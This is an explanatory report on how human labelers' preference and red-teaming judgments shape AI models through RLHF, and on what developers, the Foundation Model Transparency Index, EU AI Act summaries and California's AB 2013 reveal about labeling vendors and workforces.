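# Disclosing who labels the preference data that shapes AI models' values

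## How human judgments reach a model, and through which firms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies that build AI chatbots train their models partly on human judgments about which answers are better, safer or more harmful. Paid labelers, also called annotators, raters, data workers or crowd workers, make these judgments. They compare, rate and write answers, and sometimes attack a model to see how it fails. Most find the work through a labeling vendor, a firm that recruits and manages labelers for an AI developer. Developers rarely say which vendors they use.

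Some researchers and labor groups want disclosure of the vendors and subcontractors that label preference data, along with descriptions of their workforces. They are not asking for the names of individual workers. Whether this disclosure would make anyone more accountable for the values that models learn depends a good deal on how a labeler's choice gets into a model and how many firms stand between the labeler and the developer.

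### From one choice to a trained model

The standard method for training a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's request. Second, the developer collects preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better, and uses them to train a reward model, a model that predicts human preferences and gives each answer a score. Third, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

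Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. The developer's current model produces two answers. Answer A explains what can happen to tenants who withhold rent and suggests some safer options. Answer B declines to discuss it and recommends a lawyer. A labeler sees both answers, along with the labeling instructions (the written rules on what counts as a good or harmful answer), and picks A.

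Some labeling interfaces also ask how strongly the labeler prefers one answer. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale, though Lambert notes that the training reduced the ratings to a simple choice between the two answers. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The chosen answer may be incorrect, since the labeler only has to judge it better than the other one.

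Thousands of these records go into the reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a judge picks answer A over answer B. The reward model gives the two answers to the same prompt scores of r_A and r_B, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point higher, the probability is about 73 percent, and if it scores three points higher, about 95 percent. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

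Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices labelers made. The penalty for each record is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

After that, the labelers are no longer involved. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used labelers' rankings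 on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts with no human labels for the last step. About 40 contractors did the labeling, and the reward model trained on their choices could score any number of answers they never saw.

The formula has no term for the person who chose. If 80 of 100 labelers had preferred A in the rent example, the best-fitting gap would be about 1.4 points, and reinforcement learning would still push the model toward A. The other 20 would only make the gap somewhat narrower. Often the data for a given pair doesn't show even that much disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, but the researchers saved money by having only one contractor judge most comparisons.

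### Attacks as training data

Red-teaming data are records of people trying to make a model misbehave, with judgments of how harmful the results were. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected an early batch. A worker wrote a short plan of attack and then talked with the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The project gathered 38,961 attacks.

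Workers picked the more harmful reply, so each pick is an ordinary preference comparison in reverse. Anthropic used the picks to train a preference model, its term for a reward model, that gives higher scores to the replies workers found less harmful. The company then used those scores to choose the best two of sixteen generated replies to show, and to train models with RLHF. The larger the RLHF models were, the harder they were to attack.

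Anthropic's researchers considered "harmful" too complex and subjective to define, so they left the definition to the workers. All 324 workers were in the United States, and nearly all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where Anthropic paid $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. About 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so the working definition of harm in that dataset came mostly from them.

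### AI feedback, rubrics and constitutions

Human comparisons are now used alongside several other inputs. The cheapest is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment from a strong model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisy but not very biased, and AI judgments consistent but systematically biased in ways that can spread through the trained model.

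Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using those principles, and the revised answers become training data. A model also chooses which of two answers better fits a given principle, and these choices help train a reward model, as a human labeler's would. Anthropic's constitution has since grown into a longer text that explains the reasons behind Claude's intended character. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise describes how the company's models should behave.

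Rubrics, a newer tool, are lists of criteria for grading answers to one particular prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a museum curator requests five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric's hard rules require exactly five objects from different cultures and periods, and its softer principles cover qualities such as engaging language. A grading model can use the rubric to score many attempts at the same request. Often a model writes the rubric too, but vendors also pay professionals to write them. A criterion that a lawyer writes once may affect every attempt the model makes at that prompt.

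Developers don't publish the mix of human and AI preference data behind their latest models, so it is hard to say how much of a current model's behavior traces back to paid human choices. Lambert reports that leading developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that it provides something cheaper AI data doesn't. But a list of the people who pick between answers would leave out whoever wrote the constitution that guides the AI's choices.

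### From developer to labeler

A developer that wants human judgments usually signs a contract with a labeling vendor. The two agree on instructions, often long documents full of corner cases, and the vendor delivers data in weekly batches. According to Lambert, a small contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000, and much of the early data is discarded while the two sides work out what they want.

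In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, an investigation for the research organization SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia with data work of all kinds. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Some, like Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others, like Clickworker, Mercor and Scale AI, are platforms where a large pool of online workers takes on projects or single tasks.

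Vendors often deal with workers under another name. Scale AI has recruited through Remotasks and Outlier. Clarkson Law Firm, which is suing Scale on behalf of workers, lists both as Scale subsidiaries. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* follows a man in Brighton who answered an Outlier advertisement shortly before starting a doctorate in literature. Surge AI's contractors work through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech, and Labelbox runs a platform called Alignerr.

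Recruiters and subcontractors can add another layer. Josh Dzieza reported one such case for The Verge and New York Magazine, and his account matches the Chinese one in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). A writer given the pseudonym Katya saw a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles that offered copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer questioned her. She then joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Other workers would then check the results. The project stopped two days after she started.

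Runyon (2025) notes in *Human Layer of AI* that outsourcing firms, subcontractors and platforms each take a margin before the labeler gets paid. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* gives a pay range from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States, with up to $300 for some specialized tasks. By October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) says the better-paid work attracts laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

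A data vendor can serve several model developers, and a worker can work through several platforms. Mercor's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and about 91 percent of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which draws on The Information's account of a financial document. American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes figure of about $500 million a year from the six largest Chinese labs. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay that Longreads featured, recalls seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Knowing only a vendor's name therefore tells us fairly little about which people judged which model's answers.

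### Why the links stay hidden

Katya, a data labeler, never learned whose model she was training, and her managers spoke only of "the client". Such secrecy is normal in the industry. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, which draws on a 2023 investigation by The Verge, describes how vendors maintain it. Projects ran under code names such as "Crab Generation" and "Pillbox Bratwurst". Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and neither company's website mentioned the other. Privacy International could report a link between Surge AI and DataAnnotation.Tech only as speculation. Vendors also warned labelers not to reveal much about their work.

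The usual justification for secrecy, as *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* puts it, is that it protects clients' trade secrets. This has some merit for a project's instructions, since a rival who reads them can see which skills a developer is trying to improve and which failures worry it. It is a weaker reason for hiding that a developer is a client at all.

Buyers help keep labeling work secret. Amazon checks whether the outside labeling vendors it offers to customers through its cloud marketplace have their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it checks those employees' working conditions.

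Developers seldom tell the public which vendors they use, and vendors' claims about their clients aren't always reliable. Lambert writes that some vendors have advertised customers they never worked with. SOMO had to assemble its map from press reports, trade union statements and company publications, and Silva concedes that it is probably incomplete.

### What a developer could disclose

A developer that wanted to be open could publish four different things:

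1. the names of its vendors and their subcontractors;
2. a description of the workforce, with countries, languages, expertise and pay;
3. the labeling instructions;
4. the judgments themselves, with rates of disagreement.

Naming covers only items 1 and 2. The instructions and the judgments are separate disclosures, and a developer could make either without identifying any vendor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies' openness, has separate indicators for a developer's top five sources of new human-generated data and for the instructions given to data laborers.

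Ouyang and colleagues disclosed most of the items on the list for InstructGPT. They said they hired labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, and described them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They also released labeling instructions and reported the labelers' agreement rate. Anthropic disclosed more of the judgments themselves by publishing its whole set of red-team attacks. But it had collected those data anonymously, so Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether workers of different backgrounds attacked the model differently.

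Disagreement among labelers is awkward to disclose because a developer can measure it only by paying two or more people to judge the same pair of answers. A developer that bought one judgment per comparison has no disagreement rate to publish. Requiring it to disclose one would in effect require it to buy more labels, at least for a sample of comparisons.

### Accountable for what?

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Labeling raises two separate questions of accountability, and people who call for more transparency often treat them as one.

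One issue is working conditions: pay, hours, exposure to violent material, and a way to complain. The vendor is responsible for these as the employer or contracting party. The developer shares that responsibility because the prices and deadlines it sets affect what the vendor can offer, which is why Runyon wants buyers to trace their subcontractors down to the second and third tiers. Courts, unions and labor inspectors can already judge working conditions without considering whether the labelers preferred the right answers. Clarkson Law Firm's class actions against Scale AI and Surge AI, for instance, allege unpaid wages and the misclassification of employees as independent contractors.

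A second question is who is responsible for the judgments, and so for the values a model picks up from them. Someone had to decide, for example, that frank information about withholding rent is better than a referral to a lawyer. Ouyang and colleagues were unusually candid about who shaped their own model. They wrote that they had aligned it to their labelers' preferences but also to their own as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced it by supplying most of the prompts. By this account, the developer bears much of the responsibility, and its name is already known. It is also much less clear who would judge a complaint, since there is no equivalent of a labor court for a chatbot that is too cautious about tenancy law.

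Runyon argues that long hours, low pay and distress lead labelers to produce worse data. If so, poor treatment of labelers would eventually affect the model. But well-paid labelers can still faithfully apply bad instructions, and decent pay is not evidence that they have good judgment about harm.

How much a labeler's identity matters for a model's values depends on whether professional labelers follow their instructions or fall back on their own values, which Lambert lists as an open question. If they mostly follow instructions, the instructions are the document to ask for, and the vendor's name adds little. If they often fall back on their own views, or if the instructions leave the hard words undefined, as Anthropic's did in 2022, then a description of the workforce provides information about the model that published instructions would not.

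## What AI developers disclose about their labelers today

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a fairly detailed description of the people who had labeled their data. OpenAI said where it hired InstructGPT's labelers and how it chose them. Applicants took a screening test, and OpenAI favored those whose judgments agreed with its researchers', including judgments about which texts were sensitive. Nineteen labelers, about half the total, answered a voluntary survey; 22 percent of them were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi, and 17 percent American. Anthropic published a demographic survey with its red-teaming dataset. Of the 324 workers, 115 responded, and two-thirds of those had a college degree, about twice the share among American adults.

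Both descriptions appeared in research papers, where scientists usually describe their participants. Each covered a single project, and neither committed the company to describing the labelers for its next product. Neither company has disclosed as much about the labelers for its more recent models.

### Three indicators of openness about labelers

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the broadest comparison between companies. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs it with researchers from other universities. The index scores companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The third edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies.

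Three of the indicators concern data that people make for a developer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* prints the scoring rules alongside the answers:

- **New human-generated data sources.** The company must list its five largest sources by volume. A source can be an outside vendor, such as Scale AI, or the company's own staff. "New" means that the company acquired the data specifically to build the model.
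- **Instructions for data generation.** The company must disclose the instructions it gives each of those sources. If a vendor manages the labelers, the instructions to the vendor are the ones that count.
- **Data laborer practices.** For each source, the company must give the pay, any country where at least 25 percent of the workers are located, and a description of labor protections. A company that says it doesn't know its labelers' working conditions also gets the point.

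The 25 percent threshold keeps the answers short but leaves out some detail. A vendor with workers split evenly among five countries would have no country to report. None of the 100 indicators covers how often labelers disagreed with each other.

Eight companies scored as follows.

| Company and model | Sources | Instructions | Labor practices | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Said it acquired no new human-generated data |
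| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Described an in-house team |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Summarized instructions; said it did not know labor practices |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 0 | 0 | 0 | Described the uses of human data, not the sources |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Withheld vendors as proprietary |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Withheld sources for safety and security |
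| Meta, Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gave no information |
| OpenAI, o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gave no information |

Together they earned 8 of 24 possible points, and not one of those points went to a company for naming an outside labeling vendor.

### How to score without naming a vendor

IBM's perfect score here, part of a record 95 out of 100 overall, is based on its statement in Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data". The scorers also gave IBM the points for instructions and labor practices because it had no labelers to describe.

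IBM's statement can be true even if it trained Granite on human judgments. The index counts ready-made preference data as an existing public dataset, so none of its three indicators cover the people who made those data. IBM also lists Scale among the four firms from which it licenses data. And it generated training data with other companies' models, including Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi, partly to make Granite less harmful. If Mixtral was trained on paid labelers' judgments about harm, some of those judgments may have influenced Granite even if IBM bought no labels itself.

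AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the only one of the eight companies that earned all three points by describing actual labelers. According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, its new human-generated data come only from an internal team in Israel whose members earn $60,000 to $150,000. AI21 did not publish its exact instructions but summarized them in some detail. Evaluators "subjectively" rate answers for several kinds of bias, toxicity, misinformation and consistency, and they write a better answer when the model's is poor. The kinds of bias include "western bias" and "political bias". People in different countries may well disagree about which answers show these biases, so the description of the workforce helps a reader interpret the instructions. That description is incomplete, because AI21 also uses unnamed outside organizations to filter data and red-team its models.

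Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, described its annotation process in some detail but disclosed very little about the annotators. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* records 20 million preference pairs. Annotators from providers that Writer compared to Upwork ranked the model's outputs for helpfulness, factual accuracy and fit with what the user wanted. They received detailed onboarding and feedback on their early rounds. When asked for its sources, Writer gave broad categories such as "enterprise data partnerships", and the scorers did not award that point. They did award the point on labor practices, because Writer said it was not aware of how third parties treated their employees and the scorers accepted that as disclosure.

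There is some reason to reward an admission of ignorance, since it gives readers definite information and a company that fears losing a point may otherwise write something vague. But the resulting ranking is strange. Writer scored one on labor practices after reporting that it knew nothing, while Anthropic scored zero because it left out pay, even though it publishes wellbeing standards for its labeling vendors. Anyone using the index to judge how companies treat labelers has to read the answers behind the scores.

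### What the largest developers withheld

Anthropic told the scorers that it gets human-generated data from internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors". It described further details as "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The scorers gave Anthropic no credit for labeling instructions it had published in earlier research, because they could not tell whether the company still used them.

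Google gave a different reason, arguing in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that detailed information about training data could help attackers reconstruct or manipulate the data. In Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon says it uses human data for reward modeling, RLHF and red teaming by subject experts, but it does not identify a source. Amazon also says it writes guidelines for training annotators, but it does not publish them. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* also mentions expert red teaming of Nova Premier and says the company's testing methods "may include automated and human evaluation", without confirming that Amazon used either.

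Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report* both list all three indicators as "Not disclosed" and give no reason. This is more striking for OpenAI, given what it published about InstructGPT. OpenAI's system card for o3, released with the model, says only that the training data include information from "human trainers and researchers". That sentence begins "Like OpenAI's other o-series models", so it was evidently written to cover a whole line of models.

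Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all scored zero out of three. The companies that scored above zero sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that business-focused developers were also considerably more transparent than the rest across the index as a whole. Corporate customers may ask harder questions before they sign a contract, but the index doesn't test that explanation. With so few companies, the difference could also reflect how much effort each one put into its report.

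Average scores across all 100 indicators rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Some of the fall is probably because the index team made several indicators harder to satisfy. Wan and colleagues count human labor among the areas where companies revealed the most new information in 2024, but that improvement is less impressive than it looks because several companies were revealing that they used no human labor.

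Companies have also become less willing to take part. In 2024, 74 percent of those the index team contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30 percent did. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports and six, including Anthropic, whose reports the team prepared. The team cannot compel answers, so a company can leave questions blank and score zero on them.

### Assurances about good treatment

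Anthropic says in its system card for Claude 4 that it uses crowd workers from "data work platforms" to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and test the models adversarially. It promises to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and are committed to safe workplaces "regardless of location".

Much of this is boilerplate that isn't specific to the company or the year. The passage gives no platform names, headcount, countries or pay, and no detail ties it to Claude 4. The pay range that Anthropic published in 2022 at least let readers begin to judge whether the pay was fair.

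Anthropic's standard contract for outside services, which is public, requires firms that supply crowd work to comply with the "minimum expectations" in Anthropic's wellbeing standards and to "consider implementing" the best practices. Anthropic could enforce the first requirement, but a worker who wanted to invoke it would have to know that Anthropic was the client, and labelers often don't.

Google's answers to the index rest on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. The Partnership calls labeling and similar work "data enrichment". Google says it worked with the Partnership on five steps for the people who commission such work:

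1. choose a payment model that gives every worker more than the local living wage;
2. run a pilot before starting the full project;
3. pick workers who suit the task;
4. give them verified instructions or training materials;
5. set up clear and regular ways to communicate with them.

Google says it tried the resulting policies on a few data collection projects before extending them to the wider organization. Its answer describes a process rather than any particular workforce. The scorers gave Google no points for it because it doesn't show what Gemini's labelers earned or where they worked.

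The Partnership also offers a voluntary template for companies to publish their data enrichment practices. Google cites the sourcing guidance in its answers on labeling, but no completed template. A developer that had filled one in could easily have answered Stanford's questions, so the blank and general answers from the biggest companies suggest that few, if any, had done so for their flagship models by late 2025.

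### What the EU asks about data that people make

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Providers fill in a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

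The main audience for the European Commission's template for summarizing training content is people whose work ended up in the training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) says the template aims to help people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property, copyright and personal data. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains at some length how the template will help rightsholders. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

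The form has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web pages the company crawled, user data and synthetic data. Preference data and red-teaming data that a vendor makes to order have no section of their own. They can go under "other sources of data", which has a yes-or-no question, a box for a narrative description and space for optional comments. The form has no questions about the vendor, the workforce or the labeling instructions.

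OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) fills that box with forty words. The entry begins "OpenAI and our vendors create data" to improve the models on many tasks, and gives one example, in which experienced professionals created data representing real-world knowledge work. This confirms that OpenAI uses vendors, which is slightly more than it told Stanford about o3, but the entry gives no vendor's name, headcount or country. It also doesn't state whether anyone compared answers for harmfulness, and its one example concerns professional skill, not values.

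OpenAI is more specific elsewhere in the document, mainly where the form requires it. It identifies its web crawler as GPTBot and dates its crawling from about 2018 to December 2025. Providers must specify any AI model on the market that they used to generate synthetic data, so OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as one of the models that made training data for GPT-5.5. It adds that internal and third-party models may have produced examples for purposes that include safety. The summary does not name any of the firms that supplied people to make training data.

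The form has another field for private datasets from third parties, but it would have revealed little even if OpenAI had treated its vendors' data as one. Providers have to list these datasets only "if publicly known", so a company doesn't have to name one it has kept secret. A general description is enough for the rest, and OpenAI's says that it partnered with third parties to get data from a diverse set of domains.

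### The summaries filed so far

Companies were slow to publish summaries. In December 2025, four months after the duty took effect, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that no meaningful summaries had appeared for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. The closest were brief descriptions in OpenAI's and Google's model cards.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has since tracked the filings. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count in early August. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one and had none. The prospect of fines does seem to have led companies to produce summaries. OpenAI dated the first version of its GPT-5.5 summary July 29, 2026, four days before enforcement began and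 about three months after it put the model on the European market. Amazon last updated its summary for Nova 2 Lite on July 27.

It has done less for their quality. The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. The top grades went mostly to small or publicly minded European developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, the same as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+, as did Meta's Muse Spark. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last, with D and F.

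A good grade from the AI Accountability Lab doesn't show that a company described its labelers, because the lab scores synthetic and other data together, and a provider's account of its vendors is only part of that one component among several. In the lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), Amazon's summary got a C+ overall on both measures, but for synthetic and other data it scored 49 percent for completeness and zero for how well stakeholders could understand it.

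In August, the lab complained that summaries were hard to find, that companies did not list the websites they crawled, and that they hedged with phrases such as "may use". It did not mention labelers, understandably, because it judges companies against the Act and the Commission's notice, neither of which has a place to describe labelers. As a result, the most systematic outside check on these documents has so far put little pressure on companies to describe the people who label their preference data.

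Companies that were open with Stanford have not reliably published summaries in Europe. The lab's list of missing summaries includes four IBM Granite models and two from Writer, one of them Palmyra X5, the model Stanford had scored. The lab calls this list preliminary, and some of the summaries may exist, since they can be very hard to find. Even so, the two companies earned their high scores by answering a detailed questionnaire, and those scores may be a poor guide to how the companies behave when the questions are different.

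In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard describes the template as deliberately modest and found that collecting the summaries taught him more about the regulation than about the models. This fits what has happened with labelers, since the template has no field for labeling vendors. The AI Office is looking into compliance and can seek fines, but a company can omit its vendors and still fill in every field. The Office intends to revise the template over time. Fields for vendors and for the countries where their labelers work would need about as much space as the existing ones for crawlers.

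### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* summarizes the law as requiring AI companies to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets, the number and types of data points, and other attributes. For labeled datasets, the statute defines the types of data points as the types of labels. A developer could meet that requirement by stating that its data record which of two answers a person preferred. It would not have to state who that person was or who hired them.

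The requirement about sources and owners may not oblige developers to name their labeling vendors. A vendor that delivers preference data every week is a source in the ordinary sense, but a developer that commissions data will often own it and could argue that listing itself is enough. The law requires a high-level summary, which makes a general answer easier to defend.

Johnston thinks Anthropic and its peers aren't taking the law seriously. His main evidence is that Anthropic's disclosure appeared to him to be entirely AI-generated. He cites stylistic habits common in documents Claude writes, such as frequent headings and bullet points with bold labels. Style is weak proof of authorship, and a text Claude drafted could still be accurate and complete. His observation is better evidence of how much care the company took than of whether it broke the law.

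xAI, the developer of Grok, went further than a thin disclosure. At the end of December 2025 it sued California to block the law, arguing that the required disclosures would expose its trade secrets.

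## Three views on naming labeling firms and workforces

xAI is unusual in fighting training-data disclosure in court. Most developers simply leave their labeling vendors out of what they publish, and most of the argument about whether they should comes from outside the companies. Labor researchers and campaign groups want developers to name the firms. Companies and their lawyers resist any legal duty to reveal such details. Other work on human feedback points toward a different kind of disclosure: the rules that developers give labelers, and the judgments that come back.

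### Why labor groups want the names

Silva most directly demands that big technology companies disclose which data work services they use and under what conditions, because without this "meaningful accountability remains out of reach". Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive* uses Silva's map of vendors to argue that these companies should answer for how their suppliers treat workers.

The argument for this demand is that companies can deny responsibility for the workers who label their data. A labeler in Nairobi whose pay suddenly falls, for example, can complain to the platform that pays her, but the platform may have cut her rate because a client pushed down the price. If she reaches the client, it can reply that she works for someone else. Silva reports that when data workers went to court, Google and Meta both rejected responsibility as employers and pointed to their vendors.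 A labeler who knows her project only by a code name can't even tell which client to complain to.

Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* also reports that subcontracted data workers often have no clear way to report grievances. For example, Privacy International describes how, when Remotasks left the Kenyan market, labelers there said it still owed them for hours of work, and they had no way to get the money.

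The client's identity matters because the client often has considerable power over pay. Silva found that a single client can supply between 14 and 48 percent of a labeling firm's revenue, while the big technology companies keep several vendors and can move work between them. Appen's American labelers, who were training the Google model now called Gemini, complained about their pay, organized with support from the Alphabet Workers Union, and won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later Google ended the contract, which had supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers.

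The raise is decent evidence for naming, since a union at the client could support the labelers only because everyone knew who the client was. The end of the contract counts somewhat against naming, because knowing who the client was did not stop it from leaving, and the labelers at the new suppliers would have had to start again. A list of vendors would have to be kept current to be much use to labelers.

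Antonio Casilli, a sociologist at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, insists in Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South* that companies hide data workers on purpose. His team has interviewed more than 4,000 of these workers. He says labelers have to sign nondisclosure agreements for several reasons. Companies don't want competitors to learn about unreleased models, and they want labelers to deny doing the work if anyone asks. Model designers also worry that labelers who talk to each other will coordinate their answers and bias the data. Casilli adds that isolated workers are slow to notice how much they have in common, which makes it harder for them to organize.

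A documentary that Casilli co-wrote includes an interview with Faustine Makira, a former data worker in Kenya. She won't name the companies or clients she worked for because she believes her nondisclosure agreement could put her in jail for more than ten years. If a developer published which labeling firms it uses, a labeler who mentioned the relationship would no longer be revealing a secret. This may be the most immediate way naming firms could help workers, and it wouldn't depend on the public reading the list.

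Naming a vendor also lets people link a developer to existing evidence. Fairwork, a research project that grades digital labor platforms, had assessed four of the vendors on Silva's map, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none provided a living wage. Anyone who knows that a developer uses one of these vendors can look up the score and ask the developer about it, which isn't possible if the developer only promises to use fair platforms without naming them.

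The vendors' answers to Silva show why naming firms is useful. Appen said it had introduced new pay rates that at least match the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation overly subjective. Critics can test both replies because each comes from a named company answering a specific charge. Amazon instead referred to supply chain standards that cover all its suppliers of goods and services, and Scale did not confirm that Amazon was a client.

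Some labelers' vendors and clients are already public. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), for example, introduces one of its members by name as a search quality rater for Google products at the vendor Telus. Labelers in that position already have most of what a published list would give them, and the list would most help those who work through several layers of platforms and recruiters.

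### What alignment researchers want to know

Researchers who study whether RLHF works have their own reasons to ask about labelers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that outsiders can't judge a developer's safety training without some details of how it was done. They would have developers explain:

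- how they selected and trained the evaluators, since some evaluators may be malicious, unrepresentative or not up to the task;
- how they chose the examples for evaluators to judge;
- what kind of feedback they collected, such as a choice between two answers or a numerical score;
- what they did to control quality, and how consistent the evaluators were with each other;
- how the reward model treated disagreement, for instance as noise.

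The first item comes close to describing the workforce, but the list doesn't include the vendor's name. So Casper and colleagues support only half of what labor groups ask for. A developer could disclose everything on the list and still leave Makira unable to say whom she worked for.

Naming labeling firms might help alignment researchers spot blind spots that models from different companies could share. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each named Mercor, researchers would know that the three companies' labelers might come from much the same pool, which could give their models some of the same blind spots. Researchers would not see that possible overlap if each company said only that it used "expert contractors."

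Academic researchers don't always meet the standard they would set for companies. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of research papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025, found that reporting had improved. Papers often said where annotators were recruited and how many there were, but were much less likely to report pay, demographic background, training or rates of agreement. The audit concludes that readers without this information can't tell whether the labels support a paper's claims.

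Google's reports on its Gemini models have similar gaps. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no account in them of how Google trained or screened its labelers, only a broad statement about following best practices. Google said it considered diversity of age, race and gender presentation for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these included preference data. It also did not say how many human preferences it collected.

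### The case against making developers name their vendors

Developers seldom argue publicly against naming labeling vendors, so readers have to infer their case from legal filings about training data in general, brief answers to questionnaires, and how they act when a vendor becomes a risk to them.

The competitive argument for keeping vendors' names secret is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Suppose a developer known for coding tools hires a vendor that supplies radiologists. A rival that sees the vendor's name can guess what the developer plans to build next and try to hire the same radiologists. Developers also spend time and waste money finding a vendor that delivers reliable judgments, and a rival that knows which one they chose can avoid some of that search.

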